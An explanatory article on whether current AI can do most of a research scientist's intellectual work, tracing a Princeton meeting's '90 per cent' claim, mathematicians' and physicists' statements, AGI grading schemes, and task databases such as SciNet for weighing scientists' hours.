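# Can current AI do most of a research scientist's intellectual work? How to assess experts' claims that it can

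## Who has made the claim, and what they said

Since early 2026, some working scientists have said that artificial intelligence (AI) can already do most of the intellectual work of research: the programming, the calculation, the reading and a good part of the reasoning. Other, equally qualified scientists reply that it can do so only with an expert on hand, or that it leaves out the most important part. The best-known figure in the dispute, 90 per cent, comes from a closed meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It became public when a visitor, the Columbia University astrophysicist David Kipping, described the meeting on his podcast, Cool Worlds.

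### Models, agents, benchmarks and proof checkers

Nearly all the statements are about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that a company trains on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains it further, on worked problems and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it can answer questions, write code and work through an argument in steps. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) all run on LLMs.

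An agent is a language model with tools. The software around the model runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to it as more text, and repeats the cycle until the job is finished. Unlike a chatbot, which can suggest analysis code, an agent can also run the code, read the error message and try again.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. First Proof, a small example from February 2026, gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level mathematics questions, chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) likened the result to finishing graduate school and quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer".

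A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, it is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but people must still make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Most arguments in physics and astronomy cannot be checked this way, which may partly explain why the firmest statements about AI come from mathematicians.

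### The meeting in Princeton

The most detailed written account of Kipping's episode is *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a second-hand retelling by a blogger on the developers' site DEV Community. Its quotations differ from those in the press, so it is a guide to the substance of what people said but not to their exact words. Its last line dates the meeting to 2025, evidently a mistake for January 2026, since Kipping was by then using ChatGPT 5.2.

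The day after giving a colloquium at the Institute, Kipping attended a meeting about how AI was affecting science. A senior professor of astrophysics, whom he does not name, had called it. About thirty people were there, including some who wrote Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, large programs that simulate the formation of galaxies and cosmic structure. After a forty-minute presentation and comments from a historian by video link, the group held a general discussion.

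The professor began with programming, where he thought AI was an order of magnitude better than people. Nobody in the room disagreed. He then said AI could now do roughly 90 per cent of his own intellectual work, including analytical reasoning, mathematics and problem-solving as well as code. He added that the figure might be as low as 60 per cent or as high as 99, which would leave him anywhere from 40 per cent of the work to 1 per cent.

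The professor described a way of working more than a result. He had given agents control of his email, files, servers and calendar. His main tools were Claude and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and he kept GPT as a backup. Roughly a third of the room raised their hands to say they had done the same. He checked answers by giving the problem to a second system and discussing the result with a third. The only worked example in the retelling is Kipping's own. ChatGPT 5.2 solved an integral that Mathematica, long the standard software for symbolic mathematics, could not, and a numerical check confirmed the answer. It is a good example, but one integral is weak evidence for a figure about a whole job.

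Two other writers confirm that the Institute was holding such discussions, though neither mentions the 90 per cent figure. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz writes in *Vibe physics*, an essay that Anthropic published in March 2026, that he visited in January and that "soon after they had an emergency meeting about using LLMs". Joshua Sokol (2026), in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature for the journal Science, lists the Institute among several that "rushed to hold meetings" on the subject.

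### How one professor became "leading researchers"

The news site Decrypt reported on the podcast within the week, and the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted the article. Decrypt's article said that "leading researchers" had conceded in private that AI "now outperforms them" in much of the work that earns a scientist prestige, and called this an "admission". It also described more than one senior faculty member demonstrating agents that produced sophisticated code and analyses from a few prompts. BitDegree's *AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears* went a little further, saying that the group agreed the shift was widespread.

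Kipping himself described the audience nodding along, so the agreement in the reports was not invented, but nodding does not amount to thirty separate estimates. The reporters turned one professor's guess about his own work into a finding about scientists, and "can do 90 per cent of it" into "outperforms". The word "admission" also suggests that someone had been withholding a known fact, but the professor gave a rough number with a range around it.

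Many other scientists have made similar statements in writing, under their own names. Some are about what AI does now on its own, some about what it does with an expert in charge, and some about what it will do later. People often quote them together as if they were the same claim.

### What AI does now

Mathematicians have made the strongest claims. On 8 May 2026, Timothy Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced "PhD-level research in an hour or so" without any serious mathematical input from him. Gowers holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the phrase spread quickly. He was more exact in a passage that Olle Häggström quotes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, where he said the result was worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" and would not count as amazing. The model was building on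 work by a student, Isaac Rajagopal, and Gowers had supplied the question. A chapter is much less than a doctorate, but Häggström thought the result very close to a milestone he had proposed in 2023, an AI that could independently write a passable dissertation in mathematics.

By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, and Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them extraordinarily impressive. He still did not think LLMs "better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics". If they were, he argued, their speed would have led to many more results. Eight weeks later OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once, which considerably weakens that argument. Gowers had warned readers that his post might soon be of interest only as a record of early August.

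The mathematician Matt Baker wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* on 10 September, just after OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People had long assumed that only a well-trained human could prove important new theorems, but Baker wrote that now "autonomous AI systems are capable of doing many of the same things", often faster and better. He asked what the point of research was once machines were "in nearly all respects better than humans". But he also wrote that his notebooks contain dozens of problems that the public models cannot solve, and that "solving hard problems is only a small part of what mathematicians actually do". The rest includes finding good definitions, building theories and connecting distant subjects. Quoting only the first half of the post makes his claim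 seem much stronger than it is.

A day later, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) published in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories granted that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They were protesting against the conduct of AI companies, so they had no reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Frank Calegari (2026) took a similar position in November, in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*. He called AI "undeniably capable of making groundbreaking contributions", but complained that OpenAI's papers were atrociously written and in some cases wrong. He also denied that solving problems finishes a subject. Even if the release had settled every problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, he argued that it would no more have "solved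 number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry.

Commentators and companies tend to be less careful. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) claimed in the subtitle of *A golden age of science is coming* that AI can do things human researchers cannot, even in groups. On 23 September Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a first "discovery" in molecular biology. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, points out that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers and no longer as instruments like the microscope. Some critics object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, which deserve the credit.

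### What AI does with an expert in charge

Schwartz's essay is the best-known and most precise claim of this sort. He wrote, "My conclusion is that current LLMs are at the G2 level," using Harvard's shorthand for a second-year graduate student. Students at that stage get well-defined projects with established methods and a more or less certain outcome, and take on open-ended ones later. Schwartz had guided Claude Opus 4.5 through one such calculation to a publishable paper in two weeks, checking everything himself. He also said plainly that "AI is not doing end-to-end science yet."

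Schwartz also wrote that he now does "100% of my research with LLMs". This is a weaker claim than the Princeton professor's, despite the higher number, because 100% is the share of his research in which he uses a model, not the share of the work that the model does.

People now often compare AI to a student. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes scientists who say that using AI feels like working with "a very good graduate student" who answers in minutes instead of a week. The physics blogger 4gravitons, in *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, objects that a student's project is mainly meant to train the student, so an AI that needs the same supervision is not very useful. This is a fair objection about how useful such an AI is to a university, but it isn't evidence against the scientists' estimate of what the AI can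 do.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem, and he uses LLMs for both in his day-to-day work. "The models still need considerable supervision," he wrote on 3 October. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the flaw, much as the professor in Princeton did, and then reads it critically himself.

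### What AI will do

Schwartz expects, "by blunt extrapolation", that LLMs will reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027. Candice Chua (2026) reported in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* that he went further at a physics conference in Denver, where he predicted that LLMs would surpass human intelligence within five years. His evidence was growth in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which measures the model's size and is a loose guide to whether it can do physics. Baker thinks AI will "pretty soon" be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive.

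In an interview summarised in Ernest Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's targets as September 2026 for a system at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal of an "automated research intern". The first half of the forecast is now a claim about current AI, but a modest one, because it concerns research on AI, which happens almost entirely on computers, and an intern by definition works under supervision.

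### Those who disagree

Few serious dissenters deny that the systems are powerful. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue. But they disagree with the enthusiasts about its effects, which they think will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results someone can verify and tasks that are open-ended. Proofs and code are tasks of the first kind, but much of a scientist's day is spent on the second.

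Scientists who say that asking the questions remains a human task often sound alike but make quite different claims. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz in Denver and in a personal capacity, was describing the present. He said that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and is "at least so far, 100% our domain". He argued that LLMs give the consensus answer to a hard question, while good physicists are at their best when they do not. Schwartz's view is closer to Ginsberg's than his forecasts suggest. He thinks LLMs are "profoundly creative" but lack taste, the sense of which directions might lead somewhere. According to Chua, both men thought that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

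Three postdoctoral fellows at the University of Waterloo told Sarah Fullerton (2026), in *Why AI is not replacing scientists*, that asking questions and designing experiments to answer them is the basis of discovery, and that "this role of a scientist will never change". They argue that understanding why something happens is a uniquely human experience. They offer no test that could prove them wrong, and the article is largely career advice for students.

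Others argue about what people should want, not what models will be able to do, so no new model could refute them. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, argued in a February 2026 paper that people go into astrophysics to do it, not to learn the answers. Cecilia Garraffo, who works in the same field, told Sokol that ideally AI would become strong enough to solve hard, well-posed problems while people still chose the questions and made sense of the results. "Then we have to press the brakes," she said. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) asks mathematicians to stop wondering what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen.

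In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When the scientists were developing a specific research question, they usually brought the idea and asked for help refining or judging it. When they were still looking for a direction, they often asked the AI what to investigate.

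### Which systems they meant

The professor in Princeton spoke when ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 were current. Gowers wrote in May about ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In September, Baker was referring to both the public models that could not solve his notebook problems and the internal OpenAI models behind the Navier–Stokes proof. In December 2026, the strongest public systems are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. The 90 per cent estimate therefore applies to tools that scientists have since replaced, as do most of the failures that sceptics reported in the spring.

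## State the claim so that it can be tested

The sentence "AI can do most of a scientist's intellectual work" doesn't specify the date of the system, which scientist is meant, which tasks count as intellectual, what "most" measures, or how well the AI has to do a task before it counts as done. Two people can agree about everything a system has produced and still disagree about whether the sentence is true, because they have filled in those details differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found the same problem with "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

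### Whose work, and which parts of it

A testable claim must specify a field and a career stage. The professor in Princeton was describing his own work as a senior astrophysicist. We can infer little from his estimate about a field biologist or a chemist at the bench, and it may not hold for his own students. A doctoral student might spend most of the week on code, while the professor spends it reading drafts, raising money and deciding what the group should do next.

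"Intellectual" work normally excludes physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also exclude it in *Position*, the paper that set out Google DeepMind's levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

That still leaves open which tasks to count. The Stanford physicist Xiao-Liang Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, classes paper writing, peer review and grant proposals as non-creative burdens. Leaving them out will change the percentage. Qi also lists skills that rarely make it into papers, such as choosing a promising direction, avoiding unproductive trials and judging whether an unexpected result is an error or a discovery. The professor may have meant to include these skills in his 90 per cent, but nobody could tell from the number.

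### What "most" measures

Counting the tasks AI can do is easy, but the result depends on how finely you divide the work. If AI can program and you split "programming" into five tasks, its share of the tasks goes up even though neither the AI nor the work has changed.

Hours are a steadier measure, as long as they are the hours the work took without AI. If AI now writes a scientist's code in ten minutes, she spends almost no time programming, and counting her current hours would give AI hardly any credit for the task it does best.

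The value of the result is probably closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to measure. One good choice of problem may be worth a year of calculation, and colleagues would disagree about its value. By any measure, the share of the work AI does is different from the speed-up, which also depends on how long the remaining work takes.

### What counts as doing a task

An AI may be no use for a task, or it may help while the scientist still does most of the work. It may produce an acceptable result under supervision, with an expert steering and correcting it, or unaided, with no correction needed.

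Morris and colleagues have a separate scale of six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. This scale describes who is in charge rather than how good the work is, since a scientist may keep close control of a system that would do well without it. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in scientific discovery, writes that the human role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. But supervision can take a lot of time. If checking a derivation takes as long as doing it, the AI has done the task without saving the scientist any time.

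A claim that AI "can" do a task also needs to include a success rate. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Speed and price matter too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

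### Which system, and when

The name of a model isn't enough to identify a system. A model also needs a harness, the software that passes tasks to it and carries out its actions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts agents in unfamiliar environments and leaves them to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the higher score came from software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

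Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The drawback hardly matters for a claim about work, because scientists use computers too, but anyone making the claim has to specify the setup.

With the gaps filled, the Princeton claim might read as follows. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, running in Cursor with access to a senior astrophysicist's files, could produce acceptable work under his supervision on tasks that used to take 90 per cent of his research hours. The professor didn't say this, and he may have meant something weaker or stronger. But someone could check this version against a record of his hours and the work Claude produced.

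### An invented week

Suppose an astrophysicist works 40 hours a week on ten tasks and grades how well her AI system can do each one.

| Task | Hours | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Write and debug analysis code | 6 | Unaided |
| Search and summarise the literature | 3 | Unaided |
| Do routine algebra and integrals | 2 | Unaided |
| Make figures | 1 | Unaided |
| Build the physical model | 4 | Supervised |
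| Interpret results and look for errors | 7 | Supervised |
| Draft papers and proposals | 6 | Supervised |
| Referee other people's papers | 2 | Supervised |
| Plan the next simulation | 3 | Supervised |
| Guide students and collaborators | 6 | No use |

She can truthfully say that AI does 90 per cent of her work, because it succeeds at nine of the ten tasks, at least under supervision, or that it does 30 per cent, because the tasks it completes unaided take 12 of her 40 hours.

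Most of the gap comes from the standard. If she counts hours instead of tasks but keeps the supervised standard, the figure drops only from 90 per cent to 85. If she then requires the AI to work unaided, it drops to 30.

The other choices also change the result. Suppose the AI's code works as delivered 80 per cent of the time, and she requires 95 per cent. Programming then counts as "supervised", and the unaided share of her hours is 15 per cent. If she decides that guiding students isn't intellectual work, the AI can do 100 per cent of her intellectual tasks under supervision. If she thinks the four unaided tasks contribute only a tenth of what makes her papers worth reading, the unaided share by value is 10 per cent.

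### Schemes for grading general ability

Claims about AGI have the same gaps. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. As AGI Society noted, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Several researchers have proposed scales that would supply them.

Morris and colleagues grade a system by comparing it with adults who have the relevant skill, except at the lowest level, "emerging", where it equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system beats everybody. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT "emerging", although it was already "competent" at simple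 coding and short essays. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the rating is still "emerging" in the 2025 update, which applies to systems older than today's.

For the astrophysicist, the comparison group would be other astrophysicists, and "competent" would mean matching the median one on most of her tasks. The 90th percentile is easy to confuse with the professor's 90 per cent, but the percentile describes how well a system does a task, and the professor's figure describes how much of the work it can do. A system could do 90 per cent of the tasks only as well as the median astrophysicist. Morris and colleagues hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, and give 90 per cent as an example of the kind of rule they don't want to set. They expect the right share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent.

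According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme in 2025 for sorting systems only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of breadth instead. This matters for research because an AI that could do everything in astrophysics and nothing else would be hard to call either narrow or general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It tests ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

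This scale is a poor guide to research ability, which it can overstate or understate. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics, but the tests stop at calculus. It lost marks for hearing, which includes rhythm and musical judgement, skills few astrophysicists need. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring specialised, economically valuable know-how. Research groups pay mostly for that know-how, so an AI could score 100 per cent and still be unable to do the job.

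Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage still gets nine points from speed, though one may doubt that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain what it learns. The objection also matters for research, because a project can last for months and a collaborator who forgets every failed attempt will repeat some of them. Notes and files can partly make up for this, which is another reason to test the whole system.

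Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose scoring an AI system separately on ten mental faculties instead of giving it one total score. They would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Reasoning better than most of those adults would be weak evidence that a system can do a professor's work, so the comparison group would have to be scientists. Even then, Burnell and colleagues warn, such tests cannot replace trials of the system on the actual job from start to finish.

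Qi's proposal, the closest to research, is to count an AI as a collaborator once its contribution to a concrete project is comparable to that of a graduate student who would be a co-author. This standard is recognisable, but a single project can't show what share of a scientist's work the AI can do.

Aguilera Briones used several kinds of definition of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only when AGI was defined by performance on tasks. It failed under the definitions based on psychological testing and on how efficiently a system learns. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but the example shows how much the result can depend on the definition.

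### The argument in Nature

All these schemes judge a system by what it produces. Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the fullest case for doing so in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, and they answer the title's question yes. When we judge whether other people understand, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), without looking inside their heads. They think AI deserves the same treatment.

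Chen and three colleagues at the University of California sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's article for the university. The lowest is ordinary conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second, expert tier includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached both tiers. The third, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require because hardly any human has made one.

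Even if they are right, their conclusion doesn't establish the 90 per cent claim, because almost every adult has general intelligence and almost none could do an astrophysicist's job. The expert tier comes closer to establishing it, but olympiad questions are set problems with known answers. They also compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. That comparison may justify calling LLMs intelligent, but a scientist also has to decide what questions to ask.

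*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects to the question more than to the argument. Claims about a scientist's work are easier to test, because we can break the work into tasks and check whether AI can do them without settling what intelligence is.

### Does it matter how the AI gets the answer?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raised an old objection to the Turing test. A look-up table that paired every possible question with a good answer would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So how a system arrives at its answers is relevant evidence, and we are entitled to treat a computer differently from a person.

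This objection is hard to dismiss when the claim is about intelligence, but it is much weaker against a claim about work, because a correct derivation is just as useful if it came from a table of answers. Nobody can fill in that table for research questions that are still unsolved. The objection is still a practical warning about tests with published answers, because a model may have seen those answers before.

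In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know how LLMs work, since people built them to predict text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to assume understanding. He would accept that a system is AGI only if it did something its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. No computer program could meet that condition, because its mechanism produces everything it does. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't tell us which integrals it can solve.

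In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a better argument, because it leads to predictions. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. Likewise, an AI that matches people on a test may fail when conditions change. They cite an experiment in which LLMs often gave news sources the same ratings as human judges but used different criteria. The models stayed confident when there was little evidence, while people were more cautious.

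But overconfidence is part of a system's output, and a test that recorded confidence as well as the final rating would detect it. So we can still judge systems by their results, but the experiment is a reason to test those results more thoroughly, under new conditions and with poor evidence. Their remark that AI's proofs mostly recombine existing techniques also predates autumn 2026, when 25 Fields medallists acknowledged that LLMs can solve major outstanding problems.

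This objection mainly weakens claims about unaided work. An expert who checks every step can catch a mistake that the AI states confidently, although checking takes time.

### Understanding and responsibility

Other critics accept that the answers may be right but say that science is more than getting answers. Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, writes that automating science seems inevitable if it is just a method of observing, forming hypotheses, testing and analysing, but she asks whether the way science produces knowledge amounts to something more. Her example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, yet many scientists consider the protein folding problem unsolved because the program doesn't explain the physics or the path by which a protein folds. Morris and colleagues gave AlphaFold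 their highest grade, "superhuman", for its one task. Both judgements are reasonable, because a biologist may need only the structure, while a biophysicist may want to know why the protein folds that way.

Whether an AI understands a result is a separate question from whether scientists do. People can argue about the AI's understanding indefinitely, but scientists' understanding can be tested. One test is to give a colleague the AI's explanation and see whether she can use it to predict a case that the paper doesn't cover. Explaining a result can then be listed and graded as a separate task. An AI can fail at it even when its proof is correct, as Calegari's complaint about badly written papers suggests. *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) raises the harder case, in which AI gives physicists answers that they can't understand at all. Such answers might still count in full towards a share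 of tasks or hours, but they would be worth less to anyone who wants science to explain things.

Responsibility is a separate issue, because a scientist who signs a paper has to defend it, correct it and if necessary withdraw it. This takes little time, but she can't do it honestly without knowing the work well, and that may take days. As long as a field expects a person to vouch for every result, some of the checking will remain human work however good the AI becomes. That expectation limits how far anyone can hand over a whole job, but it doesn't show what the AI is able to do. It also doesn't affect the supervised version of the 90 per cent claim, which already includes an expert who checks the work and can answer for it.

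## List a scientist's tasks and weigh them

Calculating a real task share, rather than one from an invented week, requires a list of what scientists do and an estimate of how long they spend on each task. Labour economists have had such lists for decades. The best known is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations. A typical entry has a couple of dozen short task descriptions, with ratings of each task's importance and frequency. Economists can estimate how much of a job a new technology could take over by judging the tasks one by one.

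O*NET is too coarse to assess claims about research. It has one entry for all astronomers, so it lists the same tasks for a theorist who simulates galaxies and a colleague who builds spectrographs.

### SciNet, an O*NET for science

Lukas Althoff, an economist at Stanford, has tried to fill the gap by building a database called SciNet with Cristian Alamos. He told Carr in *Accelerating the Possible*, an interview for Stanford Impact Labs, that he sees science "as a bundle of tasks", such as running experiments, designing instruments and reviewing the literature, and that AI affects each one differently.

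The hierarchy comes from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that sorts them into domains, fields, subfields and topics. Language models worked from the top down, writing short statements in O*NET's style of what researchers in each area regularly do. Some tasks are universal, meaning nearly every researcher does them. Others are specific to one domain, such as the social sciences, or to one subfield, such as labour economics. Each task has attributes, including the hours a researcher spends on it in a year and any regulations that restrict who may do it.

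The current version has 6 domains, 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks, divided into 90,583 steps, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum. In March 2026, Althoff's *SciNet*, the project's public repository, listed 302 subfields and 26,371 task statements. The number of tasks fell by nearly three quarters between spring and autumn because the developers divided the same work differently, which is the problem with counting tasks instead of hours.

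To validate the list, the developers calibrated their method against O*NET and compared the results with thousands of papers and with protocols.io, a site where laboratory researchers post step-by-step instructions for experiments. These checks are sensible, but they work better for tasks that researchers write down. A protocol includes how long to spin a sample in the centrifuge, but neither it nor the paper includes the experiments the group considered and rejected. SciNet is therefore probably more complete on procedures than on the unwritten skills that Qi listed, such as avoiding unproductive trials.

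Many of the tasks are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic used SciNet to sort conversations between scientists and its Claude models, and first tested its sorting software on 5,000 artificial conversations with known answers. The software, itself a language model, chose the right field 83 per cent of the time but the right task only 69 per cent. Its accuracy on tasks fell to 64 per cent for the half of the conversations that did not repeat the wording of the task's label. Figures for a single SciNet task are therefore less reliable than figures for a field or for a broad category such as data analysis.

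Joseph Emmens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, produced an alternative taxonomy of scientific tasks in 2026, also organised by OpenAlex subfield. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, used this taxonomy to classify 15 million interactions with Gemini, a survey of more than 600 scientists and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models.

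The share of a scientist's tasks that AI can do depends on which AI systems are counted. A specialised model is a program like AlphaFold that makes one kind of prediction. Codreanu and colleagues found that such models and LLMs overlap little in the tasks they do. LLMs do general analysis, coding and writing, while specialised models predict, classify and simulate. An estimate that considers only chatbots and agents will miss some of the work that AI already does in structural biology or weather forecasting. The professor in Princeton was talking about LLMs, so an assessment of his claim should count only the tasks LLMs can do, but an assessment of a claim about "AI" in general should also count those that specialised models can do.

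### Where the hours go

The most detailed published weights come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study led by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Althoff. It compared about 207,000 research sessions with Claude to SciNet's estimates of researchers' hours. By those estimates, researchers spend 63.4 per cent of their working time on work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing.

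The study sorts research tasks into eight categories. According to PyTorchKR's summary, data gathering takes 28.6 per cent of research time, data analysis 27.6 per cent, and writing and communication 16.0 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports 7.1 per cent for generating ideas and hypotheses, which leaves 20.7 per cent for the other four categories. In a 40-hour week, the average researcher's time would divide like this:

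| Activity | Share of research time | Hours in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 4.2 |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 4.0 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 2.3 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 1.0 |
| Four other research categories | 20.7% | 3.0 |
| Teaching, reviewing and other non-research work | – | 25.4 |

These are averages across all fields and career stages. They are also estimates from a database rather than diary records, and PyTorchKR warns that language models produced most of the study's key measures.

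Direct surveys of scientists use other categories, but they also find that research gets less time than outsiders might expect. In 2012 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and funding agencies, surveyed scientists who held federal grants. On average, they estimated that 42 per cent of their time on those projects went on proposals, reports, compliance and other administration. That figure isn't directly comparable with SciNet's 63.4 per cent, because it is a share of project time rather than of the whole job. But it suggests that the percentage could change a good deal depending on whether we count grant proposals, which Qi classes as a burden.

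Hours are also a poor measure of importance. Anthropic surveyed 528 scientists, mostly people in the life and health sciences who already used AI, and they ranked generating ideas first among the activities that matter to their results, followed by data gathering. Yet generating ideas takes up about an hour a week. The ranking doesn't show how far ahead the first item is, so it can't be turned into percentages, but it does show that weights based on value would be very different from the ones in the table.

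If AI did all of a scientist's research except generating ideas and hypotheses, it would be doing the work that takes up 92.9 per cent of research hours. Someone could therefore accept the professor's 90 per cent figure, measured in hours, and still believe that AI contributes nothing to what many scientists consider the most important part of the job. The professor may disagree less than it seems with people who say that asking questions is a human task.

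The tasks overlap somewhat in practice, because people also have ideas while analysing data or writing. Anthropic gives this as one possible reason why so few of its research sessions are counted as idea generation. The four hours of analysis therefore include some of the judgement that matters, and an AI that did all the analysis would have to supply that judgement.

### How well AI might do each task

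Somebody has to grade the tasks before a list with hours can yield a task share. One way is to sort them by type. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, a paper on AI agents in the social sciences, sorts tasks by how easily a machine could do them and how much tacit knowledge (knowledge that people have but can't easily write down) they need.

*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) puts running regressions and making charts at the easy end, because people can specify the steps and check the output. Writing falls in a "dangerous middle zone", where a draft looks good but contains errors that only an expert would notice. Planning a study is harder still, since AI can offer options but the researcher has to choose. Finding new questions is at the hard end, and the paper calls the judgement involved "irreducibly human".

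The order is plausible, and the warning about writing usefully identifies where supervision will take the most effort. But the last label is an assertion. It would take an experiment to show that AI chooses questions worse than people do, and another to show that it always will.

Anthropic's method covers far more tasks, giving every SciNet task a score for "theoretical AI capability". 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet that is excitable in tone but includes many of the study's figures, describes the scoring. A language model decides which of two research tasks AI could do more easily. The task it picks gains points and the other loses them, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. Many such comparisons produce a ranking of the tasks. Plotting data and running statistical tests rank in the top fifth, while purifying mixtures in a laboratory and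 doing surveys on site rank in the bottom fifth.

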